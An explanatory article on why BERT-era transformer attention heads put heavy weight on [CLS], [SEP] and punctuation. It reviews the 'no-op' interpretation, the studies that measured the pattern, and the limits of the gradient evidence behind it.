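# No-op attention to [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation in BERT-era transformers

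## BERT, its special tokens and the attention head

BERT and closely related language models use attention heads to move information between the words of a text. In 2019, researchers found that many heads put most of their weight on tokens with little meaning, such as periods, commas and two artificial markers, [CLS] and [SEP]. This pattern is called no-op attention, after the "no-op", a computer instruction that does nothing. The usual explanation is that a head has to place its weight somewhere, so it places it on these tokens when it has nothing to contribute. Whether this explanation is right depends on a few details of BERT's design and training.

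### The model and its input

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) as a general starting point for language tasks such as question answering and text classification. BERT is an encoder, which means it takes in text and returns a vector, or list of numbers, for each token (a word, word fragment or punctuation mark) instead of generating text. Users then add a small output layer and fine-tune the model, which means training all of it further on their own task.

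"Bidirectional" means that each token's vector can draw on the tokens to its right as well as those to its left. In OpenAI's GPT, the closest comparable model at the time, a token could draw only on earlier tokens. Every token in BERT can therefore draw on a special token at the end of the input, whereas in a left-to-right model only the first token is available to all the others.

Most research on BERT's attention uses BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 heads in all, and represents each token by 768 numbers. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads.

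Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, using two tasks at once. In one, masked-word prediction, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict what they were. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a placeholder, [MASK], replaces 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. Because the model may have to predict even a token that looks ordinary, it needs to keep a usable representation of every token.

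The other task is next-sentence prediction. The model sees two passages and has to classify the second as the true continuation of the first or as a random passage from elsewhere in the corpus; each case makes up half of the examples. "Sentence" is a loose word here, since the passages are usually much longer than a sentence. The input has this layout:

[CLS] paragraph 1 [SEP] paragraph 2 [SEP]

The rest of this explanation uses a twelve-token example from Xiao and Zhu's textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026): "[CLS] It is raining . [SEP] I need an umbrella . [SEP]". An input with a single text has one [CLS] at the start and one [SEP] at the end.

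[CLS] stands for "classification". Its vector from the last layer serves as a summary of the whole input, and next-sentence prediction uses only that vector. Devlin and colleagues caution that without fine-tuning, the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence. [SEP] is the separator, which marks where one passage stops and the next begins. BERT also distinguishes the two passages by adding to every token a learned "segment" vector that labels it as part of the first or the second.

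Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) point out in *What Does BERT Look At?* that [CLS] and [SEP], unlike ordinary words, are present in every input and are never masked. Keras' *BertMaskedLMPreprocessor layer*, a current implementation, also inserts the markers and then picks tokens for masking only from the rest. BERT's training ran for a million steps of 256 inputs each, so both markers were available to a head in all 256 million inputs. Periods and commas are very common, but an input can lack them.

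The masked-word task scores predictions only at the selected tokens, and next-sentence prediction uses only [CLS], so neither task scores the final vector of a [SEP]. Training shapes the [SEP] vectors only indirectly, through what other tokens draw from them by attention at each layer.

### Inside one attention head

The attention head comes from the Transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Each head updates every token using a weighted sum of vectors from all tokens, including the token itself.

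Take the token "umbrella" as the one to update and call its current vector x_i. The head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and adds a learned constant, or bias, each time. This gives each token a query, a key and a value, which in BERT-base are vectors of 64 numbers:

q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q

k_j = x_j W_K + b_K

v_j = x_j W_V + b_V

The query of "umbrella" and the key of another token j together determine how much weight that token gets. The head multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, which gives a single figure, and divides it by the square root of 64, that is, by 8:

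s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / 8

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division because long vectors tend to produce large dot products. The next step is softmax, which responds so little to small changes when its inputs are large that training slows down.

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all n tokens:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_in))

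The weight α_ij is token j's share of the attention when the head updates token i. The head computes a sum of the value vectors using these weights, and the output projection matrix W_O maps the resulting 64-dimensional vector back to 768 dimensions.

The order of the last two steps makes no difference to the result, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this to rewrite the head in a form that is easier to interpret. Apply the output projection to each value vector first, and call the result the transformed vector:

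f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O

The head's output for token i is then

α_i1 f(x_1) + α_i2 f(x_2) + … + α_in f(x_n)

The vector f(x_j) is what token j would add at an attention weight of 1, and the actual weight sets the fraction of it that is added. Because f(x_j) doesn't depend on i, the position of the attending token, the transformed vector for a [SEP] is the same whether "umbrella" or "raining" attends to it, and only the weight can differ.

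### The rest of the attention block

The twelve heads of a layer work in parallel, and the layer adds up their outputs. It does not replace the token's old vector with this sum. A residual connection carries the old vector around the heads and adds it back in, after which layer normalization rescales the total. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, write the block as

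new x_i = LN(x_i + sum of the twelve head outputs)

Layer normalization (LN) subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers from each of them and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Next, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately, with its own residual connection and normalization step.

The residual connection makes it sensible for a head to do nothing. It carries the token through the layer even if every head outputs zero, which would otherwise erase the token. If only one head outputs zero, the other eleven can still update the token.

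BERT normalizes after the addition, an arrangement that Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) call Post-LN in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. Even when all twelve heads output zero, the old vector is therefore still rescaled, but nothing from any other token enters it. Most later models normalize the input to the heads instead (Pre-LN), so the residual path itself is not rescaled.

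### Why a head cannot abstain

The formula for the attention weights requires every head to attend to something. The exponential of any finite score is positive, so every token gets some weight, and the division makes the weights for each updated token sum to exactly 1.

A head cannot signal "no match" by giving every token a low score. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering all three scores by 10 leaves the weights unchanged, because the common factor cancels in the division. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) states the general result that lowering all the scores together cannot reduce the total weight on the tokens. If a query matches every key equally badly, the weights are equal. In an input of 128 tokens, each token then gets a weight of 1/128, and the head outputs the plain average of all the transformed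 vectors, which need not be small.

A head's output is therefore a weighted average of the input tokens' transformed vectors. If one coordinate of those vectors is between 3 and 5 for every token, the same coordinate of the output is also between 3 and 5, whatever the weights.

Every token's value vector includes the same bias, b_V. Since the attention weights sum to 1, averaging the value vectors leaves this bias unchanged, so the head adds b_V W_O to every token it updates, however it spreads its attention. To output zero, it has to attend to tokens where the rest of the value vector cancels this constant.

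That leaves two ways of doing little. One is to make the average itself come out close to zero, a near-zero update. The obvious route is to put nearly all the weight on a token whose transformed vector is very short. In principle a head could also average several long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel, but this gets harder as attention concentrates on one token. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, work mainly on image models, but they prove a bound that holds for any softmax head. Let one token receive at least 1 − ε of the weight, let V be the length of the longest transformed vector, and let the head's output be no longer than δ. Then the length of the favoured token's own transformed vector is at most

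(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

The other tokens share at most ε of the weight, so together they can cancel a vector of length at most εV. For example, if one token gets 95% of the weight, the longest vector has length 10 and the output has length at most 0.1, then that token's vector can be no longer than about 0.63.

The other way is a constant update, in which the head adds the same vector everywhere. This vector may be long, but if it is nearly the same for every token in every text, it carries no information, and later layers can treat it much like a fixed bias. [SEP] is a plausible source for such a vector because, at the bottom of the network, it varies between inputs only in its position and segment label.

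For a head's attention to count as a no-op, the vector it adds must be the same across texts, as well as across the tokens of each text. If the vector is shared by all the tokens of one text but changes from text to text, it may well carry information about the text as a whole. Fesser and colleagues use the term "broadcast" for adding a shared, sizeable vector. In a small model that they trained for the purpose, the shared vector carried information specific to the input.

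### Head numbers and attention maps

Papers on BERT identify a head by its layer and its number within that layer. In Clark and colleagues' notation, head 8-10 is the tenth head of the eighth layer. They found that this head links direct objects to their verbs. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) also counts layers and heads from 1. Much software counts from 0, so the same head has layer index 7 and head index 9.

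Researchers draw a head's attention map to see what the head does with a given text. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) defines the map as a square array with one row and one column for each input token, so the map for the umbrella example is 12 by 12. Usually, each row represents a token that the head is updating, each column represents a token that it can draw on, and darker cells show larger weights. Clark and colleagues instead draw lines between two side-by-side copies of the text. Darker lines show larger weights, and the lines for the smallest weights are invisible.

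Each row of the array sums to 1, but column totals can vary. A head that attends to the previous token produces a diagonal line just beside the main diagonal. When nearly all tokens attend to the same token, that token's column appears as a dark vertical stripe. In a 128-token input, the average column total is 1, but a token that receives a weight of 0.9 from every row has a column total of about 115. Kovaleva and colleagues found that these stripes mostly correspond to [CLS] and [SEP].

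A stripe is easy to misread as a sign of importance because the map shows the weights α_ij but not the transformed vectors. Fesser and colleagues stress that a token that adds almost nothing can therefore produce the same stripe as one that adds the same long vector to every position in the text. In *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of more than 150 studies of the model, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) caution more broadly that the patterns of individual heads do not give the full picture, because attention is only one step in a stack of layers with non-linear transformations in between.

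## How much attention [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation receive

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base, more than half of all attention goes to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues obtained this figure from 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each made up of two consecutive paragraphs with at most 128 tokens in total. They placed [CLS] and [SEP] as in BERT's pretraining but masked no words. Most segments were close to the full length and contained two [SEP] tokens, so evenly spread attention would give the two tokens about 1/64 of the total, and half is about 32 times that share.

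Heads in the early layers attend most to [CLS], heads in the middle layers to [SEP], and heads in the deepest layers to periods and commas. Together, these tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention. When a head updates a [SEP], over 90% of the weight goes to that token and the other [SEP].

Other simple patterns are much rarer. Clark and colleagues found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next. Most heads put little attention on the token they were updating. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no single word typically received more than 10% of it.

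The uncased version of BERT, which converts all text to lower case, showed a similar pattern. Clark and colleagues took this as a sign that the pattern had a systematic cause rather than being an accident of one training run. Two models are a small sample, but researchers who later trained their own English BERT models from scratch also found strong attention to these tokens.

### How the choice of metric changes the picture

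The figure of one half is the total weight on both [SEP] tokens. Other studies report averages per token or correct for the length of the text, and the same head can look different under each measure. Suppose that in the twelve-token umbrella example, a head uses the same weights whichever token it is updating: 0.12 for [CLS], 0.20 for the first [SEP], 0.30 for the second, 0.05 for each period and 0.04 for each of the seven words.

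| Token type | Number of tokens | Total for the category | Average per token | Highest column total divided by length | Average per token relative to even attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.44 |
| [SEP] | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| Periods | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Words | 7 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Words receive more than twice as much attention in total as [CLS], but [CLS] receives three times as much per token. Totals tend to be higher for categories with many tokens, so they mean little without the category's share of the text. Here, words make up 58% of the tokens and get 28% of the attention.

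Kovaleva and colleagues used the measure in the fifth column. They added up a token's column in the attention map and divided by the number of tokens in the input. If a type occurred more than once, they kept only the highest value, which is why [SEP] scores 0.30 in the table and not 0.50. If the text had a single [SEP] that drew the whole 0.50, the score would rise to 0.50 even though the words would get as much attention as before. In their data, [SEP] did score higher on SST-2, which involves judging the sentiment of single sentences, than on any other task, which they attributed to the inputs having one [SEP] instead of two.

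Dividing a column total by the length gives the average weight that a token receives, but this average doesn't account for input length. When attention is spread evenly, each token receives less weight in a longer input. A weight of 0.12 on [CLS] is 1.4 times the even share in a 12-token input, but 15 times the even share in a 128-token input. *The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this with a score called sieve bias, which is the average weight on the tokens of interest divided by the average weight on all tokens. The weights for each updated token sum to 1, so the average weight on all tokens is always 1 divided by the length, and the score in the last column is the average per token times 12.

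Rogers and colleagues note that many studies of attention between words leave out the special tokens altogether. They object that conclusions from the remaining weights are unsafe if the special tokens matter to the model's predictions. In the example, dropping [CLS] and [SEP] would discard 62% of the head's attention. Leaving them out can be harmless for narrower purposes, however. Clark and colleagues looked for heads that follow grammatical relations by checking which word each head attends to most, and ignoring [CLS] and [SEP] made no significant difference to the accuracy of most heads.

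### How many heads follow the pattern

A layer's average attention to [SEP] can be the same whether a few heads attend to it almost exclusively or many attend to it moderately. Three groups have sorted the heads into types, and their results differ less than they appear to.

Kovaleva and colleagues sorted attention maps by appearance. They fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and labelled about 400 maps by hand. Their five classes were

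- vertical: stripes, mainly on [CLS] and [SEP];
- diagonal: attention to the previous or next token;
- vertical and diagonal combined;
- block: attention within each of two sentences;
- heterogeneous: everything else, with no fixed structure.

The vertical class made up 30% of the labelled maps. They then trained an image classifier on the labels, which reached an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect), and applied it to up to 1,000 examples per task. They used the heterogeneous class as an upper limit on the share of heads that might encode linguistic structure. It ranged from 32% on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, to 61% on QQP, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same. Rogers and colleagues later summarized this as less than half of the heads, which does not hold for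 QQP. The remainder is not all attention to special tokens, since it includes the diagonal and block maps.

*How Far Does BERT Look At*, by Guan, Leng and colleagues, grouped the 384 heads of BERT-large automatically, which avoids the objection that people who label heads by hand see the patterns they expect. It described each head by 21 numbers: its average attention to [CLS], to [SEP], to commas, to periods, to the token itself, and to other tokens at 16 ranges of distance. A standard clustering method, run on 1,000 inputs from the question-answering dataset SQuAD, produced four groups. One group, with 13% of the heads, had strong vertical stripes in its attention maps and was mainly in the higher layers. Another 34%, mainly in the middle layers, mixed stripes with broad attention over the text. The other two groups each had about a quarter of the heads; one attended broadly and the other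 to nearby tokens. Refitting the clusters on random halves of the data left about 95% of the assignments unchanged.

Nearly half of BERT-large's heads had pronounced stripes, but only about one in eight had little besides stripes. Guan and colleagues chose four groups because people could interpret them, though three or five groups were also stable.

Pande and colleagues got a much higher count, classifying 73% of heads on average as "delimiter heads". They trained a BERT-base model themselves, fine-tuned it on four GLUE tasks and looked for heads whose sieve bias for [CLS] and [SEP] was above 3. Because a few extreme inputs can inflate a head's average, they also required a statistical test over 1,000 inputs to show that the true mean was above 3.

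The threshold depends on the length of the text and can be low. A two-passage input has three special tokens, and in a text of 128 tokens a head qualifies if they jointly receive more than 9/128, or 7%, of its attention. In a 12-token text, they would need more than 75%, so the head in the table, at 62%, would not qualify. A delimiter head in this sense may therefore give most of its attention to words. Many also had other roles, such as attending to neighbouring tokens or to grammatically related words. The 73% shows that a preference for the special tokens is widespread across BERT, whereas Guan and colleagues' 13% is closer to the share of heads that do little else.

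Pande and colleagues found delimiter heads in every layer except the first, which had few or none. In the last three layers, attending to delimiters was often the only role they could identify.

### Before and after fine-tuning

The stripes come from pretraining and mostly survive fine-tuning. Kovaleva and colleagues had expected training on a task to create stripes on the words that matter for it. They measured attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words before and after fine-tuning. Some heads attended more to nouns and direct objects after training on MRPC, QQP and a task on whether one text implies another, and more to negation words after training on a question-answering task. But these weights were negligible next to those on [CLS] and [SEP], which accounted for almost all the stripes. This result does not conflict with Clark and colleagues' finding on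 periods and commas, because Kovaleva and colleagues did not test punctuation.

The order by depth also held on all seven tasks, with [CLS] favoured in earlier layers and [SEP] in later ones. Guan and colleagues likewise found similar proportions of the four head types in BERT-large before and after fine-tuning on each of three tasks.

The changes that do occur are concentrated near the output. Kovaleva and colleagues compared attention maps and found that the last two layers changed most on every task except QQP. Pande and colleagues found that in the last four layers, the preference for [SEP] fell, the preference for [CLS] hardly moved, and attention within each sentence rose. They count this in favour of the no-op explanation, reasoning that heads that become useful for a task rely less on a default. The steady preference for [CLS] would also be expected if the model simply kept attending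 to the token from which classification tasks read their answer.

### A BERT trained on program code

Sharma and Fard (2022) appear to contradict all of this in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*. They trained a BERT-base model from scratch on Java code and found that its heads gave [CLS] and [SEP] average weights of only 0 to 0.10, which they contrast with a range of 0 to 0.6 in Clark and colleagues' data for English. Identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables, functions and classes, received 30% to 45% of the attention in nearly all layers.

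The two sets of figures may not use the same measure. Sharma and Fard describe dividing the total attention to each special token by its number of occurrences, whereas Clark and colleagues added up the attention to both [SEP] tokens, which can account for a factor of two in a standard input. Undoing the division would raise the highest Java value for [SEP] from 0.10 to about 0.20, still far below 0.6, and an input would need six [SEP] tokens to close the gap. The division doesn't affect [CLS], which occurs once. The models also differ in which token receives more attention at each depth. In the Java model, [SEP] receives more than [CLS] in every layer, even without the correction, while in the English model [CLS] leads in the early layers. The published code for the Java study, *Code Attention BERT*, builds on Clark and colleagues' scripts, so the two studies are less likely to have extracted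 the weights differently.

Normalization has a larger effect on the comparison with identifiers. The 30% to 45% reported for them must be a total for the whole category, because four identifiers at 30% each would exceed 100%. Sharma and Fard note that identifiers are among the most frequent tokens in code. If a third of the tokens are identifiers, uniform attention would give them a third of the weight. The figures therefore do not establish that a typical identifier receives more attention than [CLS]. In a 128-token input, a weight of 0.10 on [CLS] would be about 13 times its share under uniform attention.

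Saad and Sharma (a different Sharma) checked this more directly in *Naturalness of Attention* (2023). They examined CodeBERT, which has the same design as RoBERTa, a retrained and improved BERT, and was trained on text and code in six programming languages. On 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets, the start and end markers received higher average attention than any category of code token. The start marker led in layers 2 to 4, the end marker peaked in layers 5 to 7, and attention to the start marker then rose again until layer 10. Saad and Sharma state that this agrees with Clark and colleagues and contradicts the earlier study of Java. The low values are therefore not due to program code as such.

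The amount of training is a more plausible explanation. Sharma and Fard trained their model on about 165,000 code samples, using one graphics processor for four days. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that language models in general develop heavy attention to a fixed token only after effective optimization on enough data. However, the Java model did well on its two pretraining tasks, predicting 87% of the masked tokens and classifying 95% of the sentence pairs correctly, although these scores may reflect Java's repetitiveness more than how well the model learned. Results from a single model cannot separate the effect of the small corpus from that of leaving out natural language.

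Even the Java model partly fits the English pattern. Its heads attended most to identifiers, followed by separators such as semicolons, commas and braces, but in the last layer separators received the most attention. Separators are the nearest Java equivalent of the periods and commas that BERT's deepest heads attend to heavily. The figures again add up attention across a whole category of very common tokens, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

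### RoBERTa, multilingual models and recent encoders

RoBERTa, whose start and end markers are &lt;s&gt; and &lt;/s&gt;, was pretrained without next-sentence prediction, which left its start marker with no classification task. The stripes remain, so next-sentence prediction can hardly be their cause. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found similar vertical patterns in RoBERTa-base and BERT-base. In the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa-large, attention also moves from the start marker in early layers to the end marker in late ones, according to *What are you sinking?* (2025).

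The same shift is a nuisance for people who use the [CLS] vector to summarize a sentence. *JTCSE* (2025), which presents a method for training such vectors, notes that the deeper layers of BERT-like models attend disproportionately to [SEP] or the final punctuation mark instead of [CLS].

Newer work treats the pattern in BERT as one case of an attention sink, a token that draws much attention regardless of its meaning. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes both [CLS] and [SEP] as sinks in BERT's deeper layers. This description leaves out the order that Clark and colleagues and Kovaleva and colleagues measured, in which [CLS] dominates in the early layers.

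In ModernBERT, a recent redesign of the encoder, most heads attend only to nearby tokens, so BERT's percentages for [CLS] and [SEP] do not carry over to the model as a whole. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports that in the large version, only every third layer (10 of 28) lets a token attend to the full input. In the other 18, a token can attend to at most 64 positions on either side. In a 500-token text with markers only at the two ends, about 370 tokens cannot attend to either marker in those layers, so a head that needs a default target for them has to use an ordinary token.

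### What sets these tokens apart

Unlike ordinary words, periods and commas, [CLS] and [SEP] are always present and never masked. For periods and commas, Clark and colleagues point instead to frequency, since these are the most common tokens apart from "the".

Frequency alone does not predict how much attention a token receives, although all the favoured tokens are frequent and Rogers and colleagues repeat frequency as the explanation for punctuation. A 128-token input of five ordinary sentences has five periods and only two [SEP] tokens, but [SEP] draws far more attention in the middle layers. "The" is more common than periods or commas, yet Clark and colleagues do not report it as a favoured target.

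Being present in every input is also not enough to make a token attract heavy attention. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) examines NLLB-200, a translation model in which a second network, the decoder, writes the translation while attending to the source sentence. Averaged over four African languages, the source's end marker receives about 83% of this attention, and the words that carry the content receive about 12%. A tag naming the source language is also present in every input but receives only about 2%. The paper suggests that the end marker receives more because its position makes it a natural boundary for the decoder. BERT's [CLS] and [SEP] are also both present in every input, yet which of them receives more attention changes with layer depth.

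Puccetti and colleagues tested the role of token frequency by retraining. They started from a few coordinates in BERT's vectors, which they call outlier dimensions, where the model has unusually large normalization parameters. The size of a token's values at these coordinates correlates with the token's frequency in the training data and with how much attention the token receives from all the others. When the researchers set these parameters to zero, the vertical stripes in the tenth layer's attention map disappeared in one example.

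They then trained three versions of a smaller BERT and measured how much accuracy each lost on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, when they disabled its most important outlier dimension:

| Training text | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the dimension disabled |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| One [SEP] per 256 tokens, about a tenth as many | 79.2% | 47.4% |
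| [SEP] after every sentence, many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Puccetti and colleagues cut the number of [SEP] tokens by a factor of ten, leaving one in every input, and the model came to depend even more heavily on a single outlier dimension. Flattening the frequencies of ordinary tokens nearly removed this dependence, although [SEP] remained as common as before. They conclude that uneven token frequency contributes to the outlier dimensions and that [SEP] is part of the effect.

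This evidence is indirect for attention to [SEP] because the retraining experiment measured accuracy, not attention weights. The third model was also worse overall, which may explain part of its smaller loss. Puccetti and colleagues leave open whether the special tokens matter here because of their role in the input or because they are so frequent.

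## The no-op reading and the first evidence for it

Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to [SEP] as a sort of "no-op" when its function does not apply. They had first considered whether heads might draw something useful from [SEP] when it receives half of a layer's attention, but decided against that explanation. They called the no-op reading speculation, and supported it with one illustrated head and one measurement.

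### The rejected alternative: [SEP] as a collector

[SEP] follows each passage, so it would be a convenient place to keep a summary. Some heads could gather information from the passage into the [SEP] vector, and heads in later layers could pass that information to the words. Attention to [SEP] would then be high because the token is informative.

A head has to draw on many tokens to gather a summary, but Clark and colleagues found that heads updating [SEP] put over 90% of their attention on the two [SEP] tokens. [CLS] does have to summarize the input in the last layer, because BERT uses it there for next-sentence prediction, and the heads updating it attend broadly. Their attention has an average entropy of 3.89 nats, which is about as broad as even attention over 49 tokens.

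The 90% figure counts against the collector hypothesis but doesn't settle it, because a token's share of attention can differ from its share of what [SEP] receives. Suppose a head updating [SEP] puts 0.92 of its attention on [SEP] tokens, whose transformed vectors have length 0.1, and 0.08 on words, whose transformed vectors have length 5. The [SEP] tokens add a vector of length at most 0.092, while the words can add up to 0.4. If [SEP] has a very short transformed vector, as one version of the no-op reading requires, the 90% figure is weak evidence that [SEP] gathers nothing. An average over heads can also hide a few that do collect information, and the residual connection could preserve a summary that [SEP] gathered in a single layer. Later experiments that look directly for stored information are a better test.

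### Head 8-10 and the idea of a fallback

A specialized head's function does not apply to most tokens, but softmax still makes the head attend to something. Clark and colleagues illustrate this with head 8-10, in which direct objects attend to their verbs. In "I need an umbrella", "umbrella" should attend to "need", but "an" and the period are not direct objects. In the attention maps for this head, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

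Clark and colleagues used Wall Street Journal articles with grammatical annotations to measure how well the head follows the relation. They treated the word each direct object attended to most as the head's prediction of the verb. This prediction was correct 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed rule, which always chose the word two places to the left. BERT's pretraining included no grammatical labels.

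The 86.8% accuracy shows that head 8-10 links direct objects to their verbs, but not that it attends to [SEP] for other tokens, because Clark and colleagues calculated it only for direct objects. They also ignored [CLS] and [SEP] when picking the most-attended word, so an object that gave 0.90 of its attention to [SEP], 0.06 to the right verb and less to every other word would still count as correct. They give no figure for head 8-10 with the special tokens included, and they don't say what other nouns, such as subjects, attend to. On the no-op reading, those nouns should attend to [SEP] too.

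Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, answers a simplified version of the question of why a head would fall back on [SEP] rather than an ordinary word. Each input consists of a start token, one trigger token and other tokens with random content. The head has to output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. Ran-Milo proves that as the worst-case error of a single-layer softmax model approaches zero, its attention weight on the start token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

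The proof relies on the head having to output zero away from the trigger but a value that depends on the ordinary tokens at the trigger. If the head put noticeable weight on an ordinary token while outputting zero, that token's transformed vector would have to be close to zero, so the head could not pass on information about it at the trigger. The start token is the only one whose information the head never has to pass on, so only its vector can safely be zero. Similarly, if head 8-10 has to pass on information about verbs, it cannot give them near-zero vectors, but it can give [SEP] one.

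The theorem covers left-to-right models with an exact target of zero. For models with several layers, it guarantees only that the fallback appears in at least one layer and at one position. Whether BERT's heads face such a task is an empirical question.

### What the gradient test measures

Clark and colleagues then tested how strongly BERT's predictions depend on attention to [SEP]. They measured the loss from masked-word prediction, which is high when the model gives the correct words a low probability. For each attention weight, they computed the size of the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Attention to [SEP] becomes high at layer 5, and from that layer on the gradients for [SEP] are very small. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs.

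The following derivation, which is not in their paper, breaks this gradient down into its parts. It uses only the fact that a head's output o_i is the sum of the terms α_ij f(x_j).

Let L be the loss and g_i its gradient with respect to o_i. This is a list of 768 numbers, one for each coordinate of the output, showing how fast the loss rises as that coordinate rises. Increasing the weight α_ij by a small amount δ, with every other weight fixed, adds δ f(x_j) to the output. The loss then changes by δ times the dot product of g_i and f(x_j), so

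∂L/∂α_ij = g_i · f(x_j)

The same number results from the 64-dimensional value vector v_j and the gradient at the head's output before the projection.

This dot product can be small because f(x_j) is short, because g_i is short, or because the two vectors are nearly at right angles. A short g_i means that the loss hardly depends on what this head adds to token i. A short g_i cannot explain why [SEP] has a smaller gradient than a word in the same row of the attention map, because g_i is the same for the whole row. It can affect comparisons between layers, though. In the last layer, for instance, g_i is zero for every token whose prediction the loss does not score, so gradients there can be small for reasons unrelated to [SEP].

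The formula omits the attention weight. The gradient measures the effect of [SEP] per unit of attention, and [SEP] gets a great deal of attention. If two [SEP] tokens split half the attention equally in a 128-token input, each has a weight of 0.25, while the other 126 tokens average about 0.004. Each [SEP] then has roughly 60 times the weight of a typical token, so its gradient would have to be more than 60 times smaller before its weight times its gradient fell below that of a typical token.

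### Attention taken from [SEP] has to go somewhere

The test changes one weight at a time, which softmax does not allow. Because the weights sum to 1, a head that attends less to [SEP] has to attend more to other tokens. If it moves a small weight δ from [SEP] to token k, the loss changes by approximately

δ g_i · (f(x_k) − f(x_SEP))

The effect of moving attention from [SEP] to token k therefore depends on the difference between the two transformed vectors. If the [SEP] term is close to zero, the change is about equal to the effect of adding more of token k, which may be large. For example, if a head updating "umbrella" has a gradient of 0.01 for [SEP] and 2 for "raining", moving 0.1 of the weight from [SEP] to "raining" raises the loss by about 0.199. Using the [SEP] gradient alone would give a change of 0.001.

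The small gradients thus support the claim that [SEP] adds little per unit of attention, but not the stronger claim that the amount of attention on [SEP] is irrelevant. On the no-op reading, the amount should matter a good deal, because a high weight on [SEP] keeps the other tokens' vectors out of the head's output.

The single-weight gradient also depends on where the model adds its bias. Every transformed vector contains the same bias term, b_V W_O. If this term were moved out of the head and added once to the layer's output, BERT would compute the same function, because the attention weights sum to 1. But every gradient would shift by g_i · (b_V W_O), which could make a small gradient large. The differences between gradients would not change, so they are safer to interpret.

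To disable a head in fine-tuned BERT, Kovaleva and colleagues made it give every token in the input the same weight. For a head that attends mostly to [SEP], this moves most of the weight off [SEP] and makes the head add an average of all the tokens, so the head is still active. Accuracy fell for some heads and rose for others. The experiment doesn't show whether accuracy fell because the model lost the head's usual pattern or because the added average did harm.

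Fesser and colleagues separated the two effects in image models, which process patches of an image as tokens. They selected heavily attended tokens with short value vectors and measured how interventions changed the model's final representations. Setting such a token's value vector to zero had little effect, but giving it an ordinary value vector or removing the attention to it was disruptive. A token in these models can therefore add almost nothing while the attention it absorbs still matters. The experiments don't show how common this is in BERT.

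### Near-zero update or constant update

Clark and colleagues did not specify whether a head that attends to [SEP] as a no-op adds almost nothing or adds the same vector every time. Their evidence is more relevant to one possibility than the other.

The finding that [SEP] attends mainly to [SEP] best fits a constant update. A token that receives little information from the words can keep nearly the same vector from one text to the next, whatever that vector's length. The reservation about the 90% figure applies here too. Head 8-10 does not help decide between the two readings, because non-nouns in that head would attend to [SEP] in either case.

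The small gradients suggest that the update is near zero. A long constant vector would normally produce a noticeable gradient, because doubling the attention weight on it would double a sizeable addition to the token. But layer normalization removes the mean, so a vector that adds the same amount to all 768 numbers would have no effect and a gradient of exactly zero, however long it is. Small gradients are also compatible with any other vector whose direction has little effect on the loss.

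A large gradient would not have refuted the constant version. If later layers rely on a fixed vector as they do on a bias, changing its size would hurt predictions even though it carries no information about the text. The lengths of the transformed vectors, and how much they vary between texts, distinguish the two versions better than the gradient does.

### One head and twelve layer averages

The claim that BERT generally uses [SEP] as a default rests on much less evidence than the description of its attention. Clark and colleagues cite example maps for the behaviour of individual heads, but Rogers and colleagues warn that published attention maps are often cherry-picked and should not count as definitive evidence. For clarity, Clark and colleagues also left out the lines to [SEP] in the maps for head 9-6, which links prepositions and their objects, so readers cannot check whether that head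 also defaults to [SEP].

The evidence for the function of head 8-10 is stronger. Rogers and colleagues note that Htut and colleagues, using different data and methods, also found heads that attend to objects more than position alone would explain. They also cite Hoover and colleagues' suggestion that several heads handle direct objects together. If so, it is harder to establish when the function of any one of them "does not apply". Inferring this from the head's attention to [SEP] would be circular. Researchers first need to identify the function from labelled data, and can then compare how often the head attends to [SEP] when the relation is present and when it is absent.

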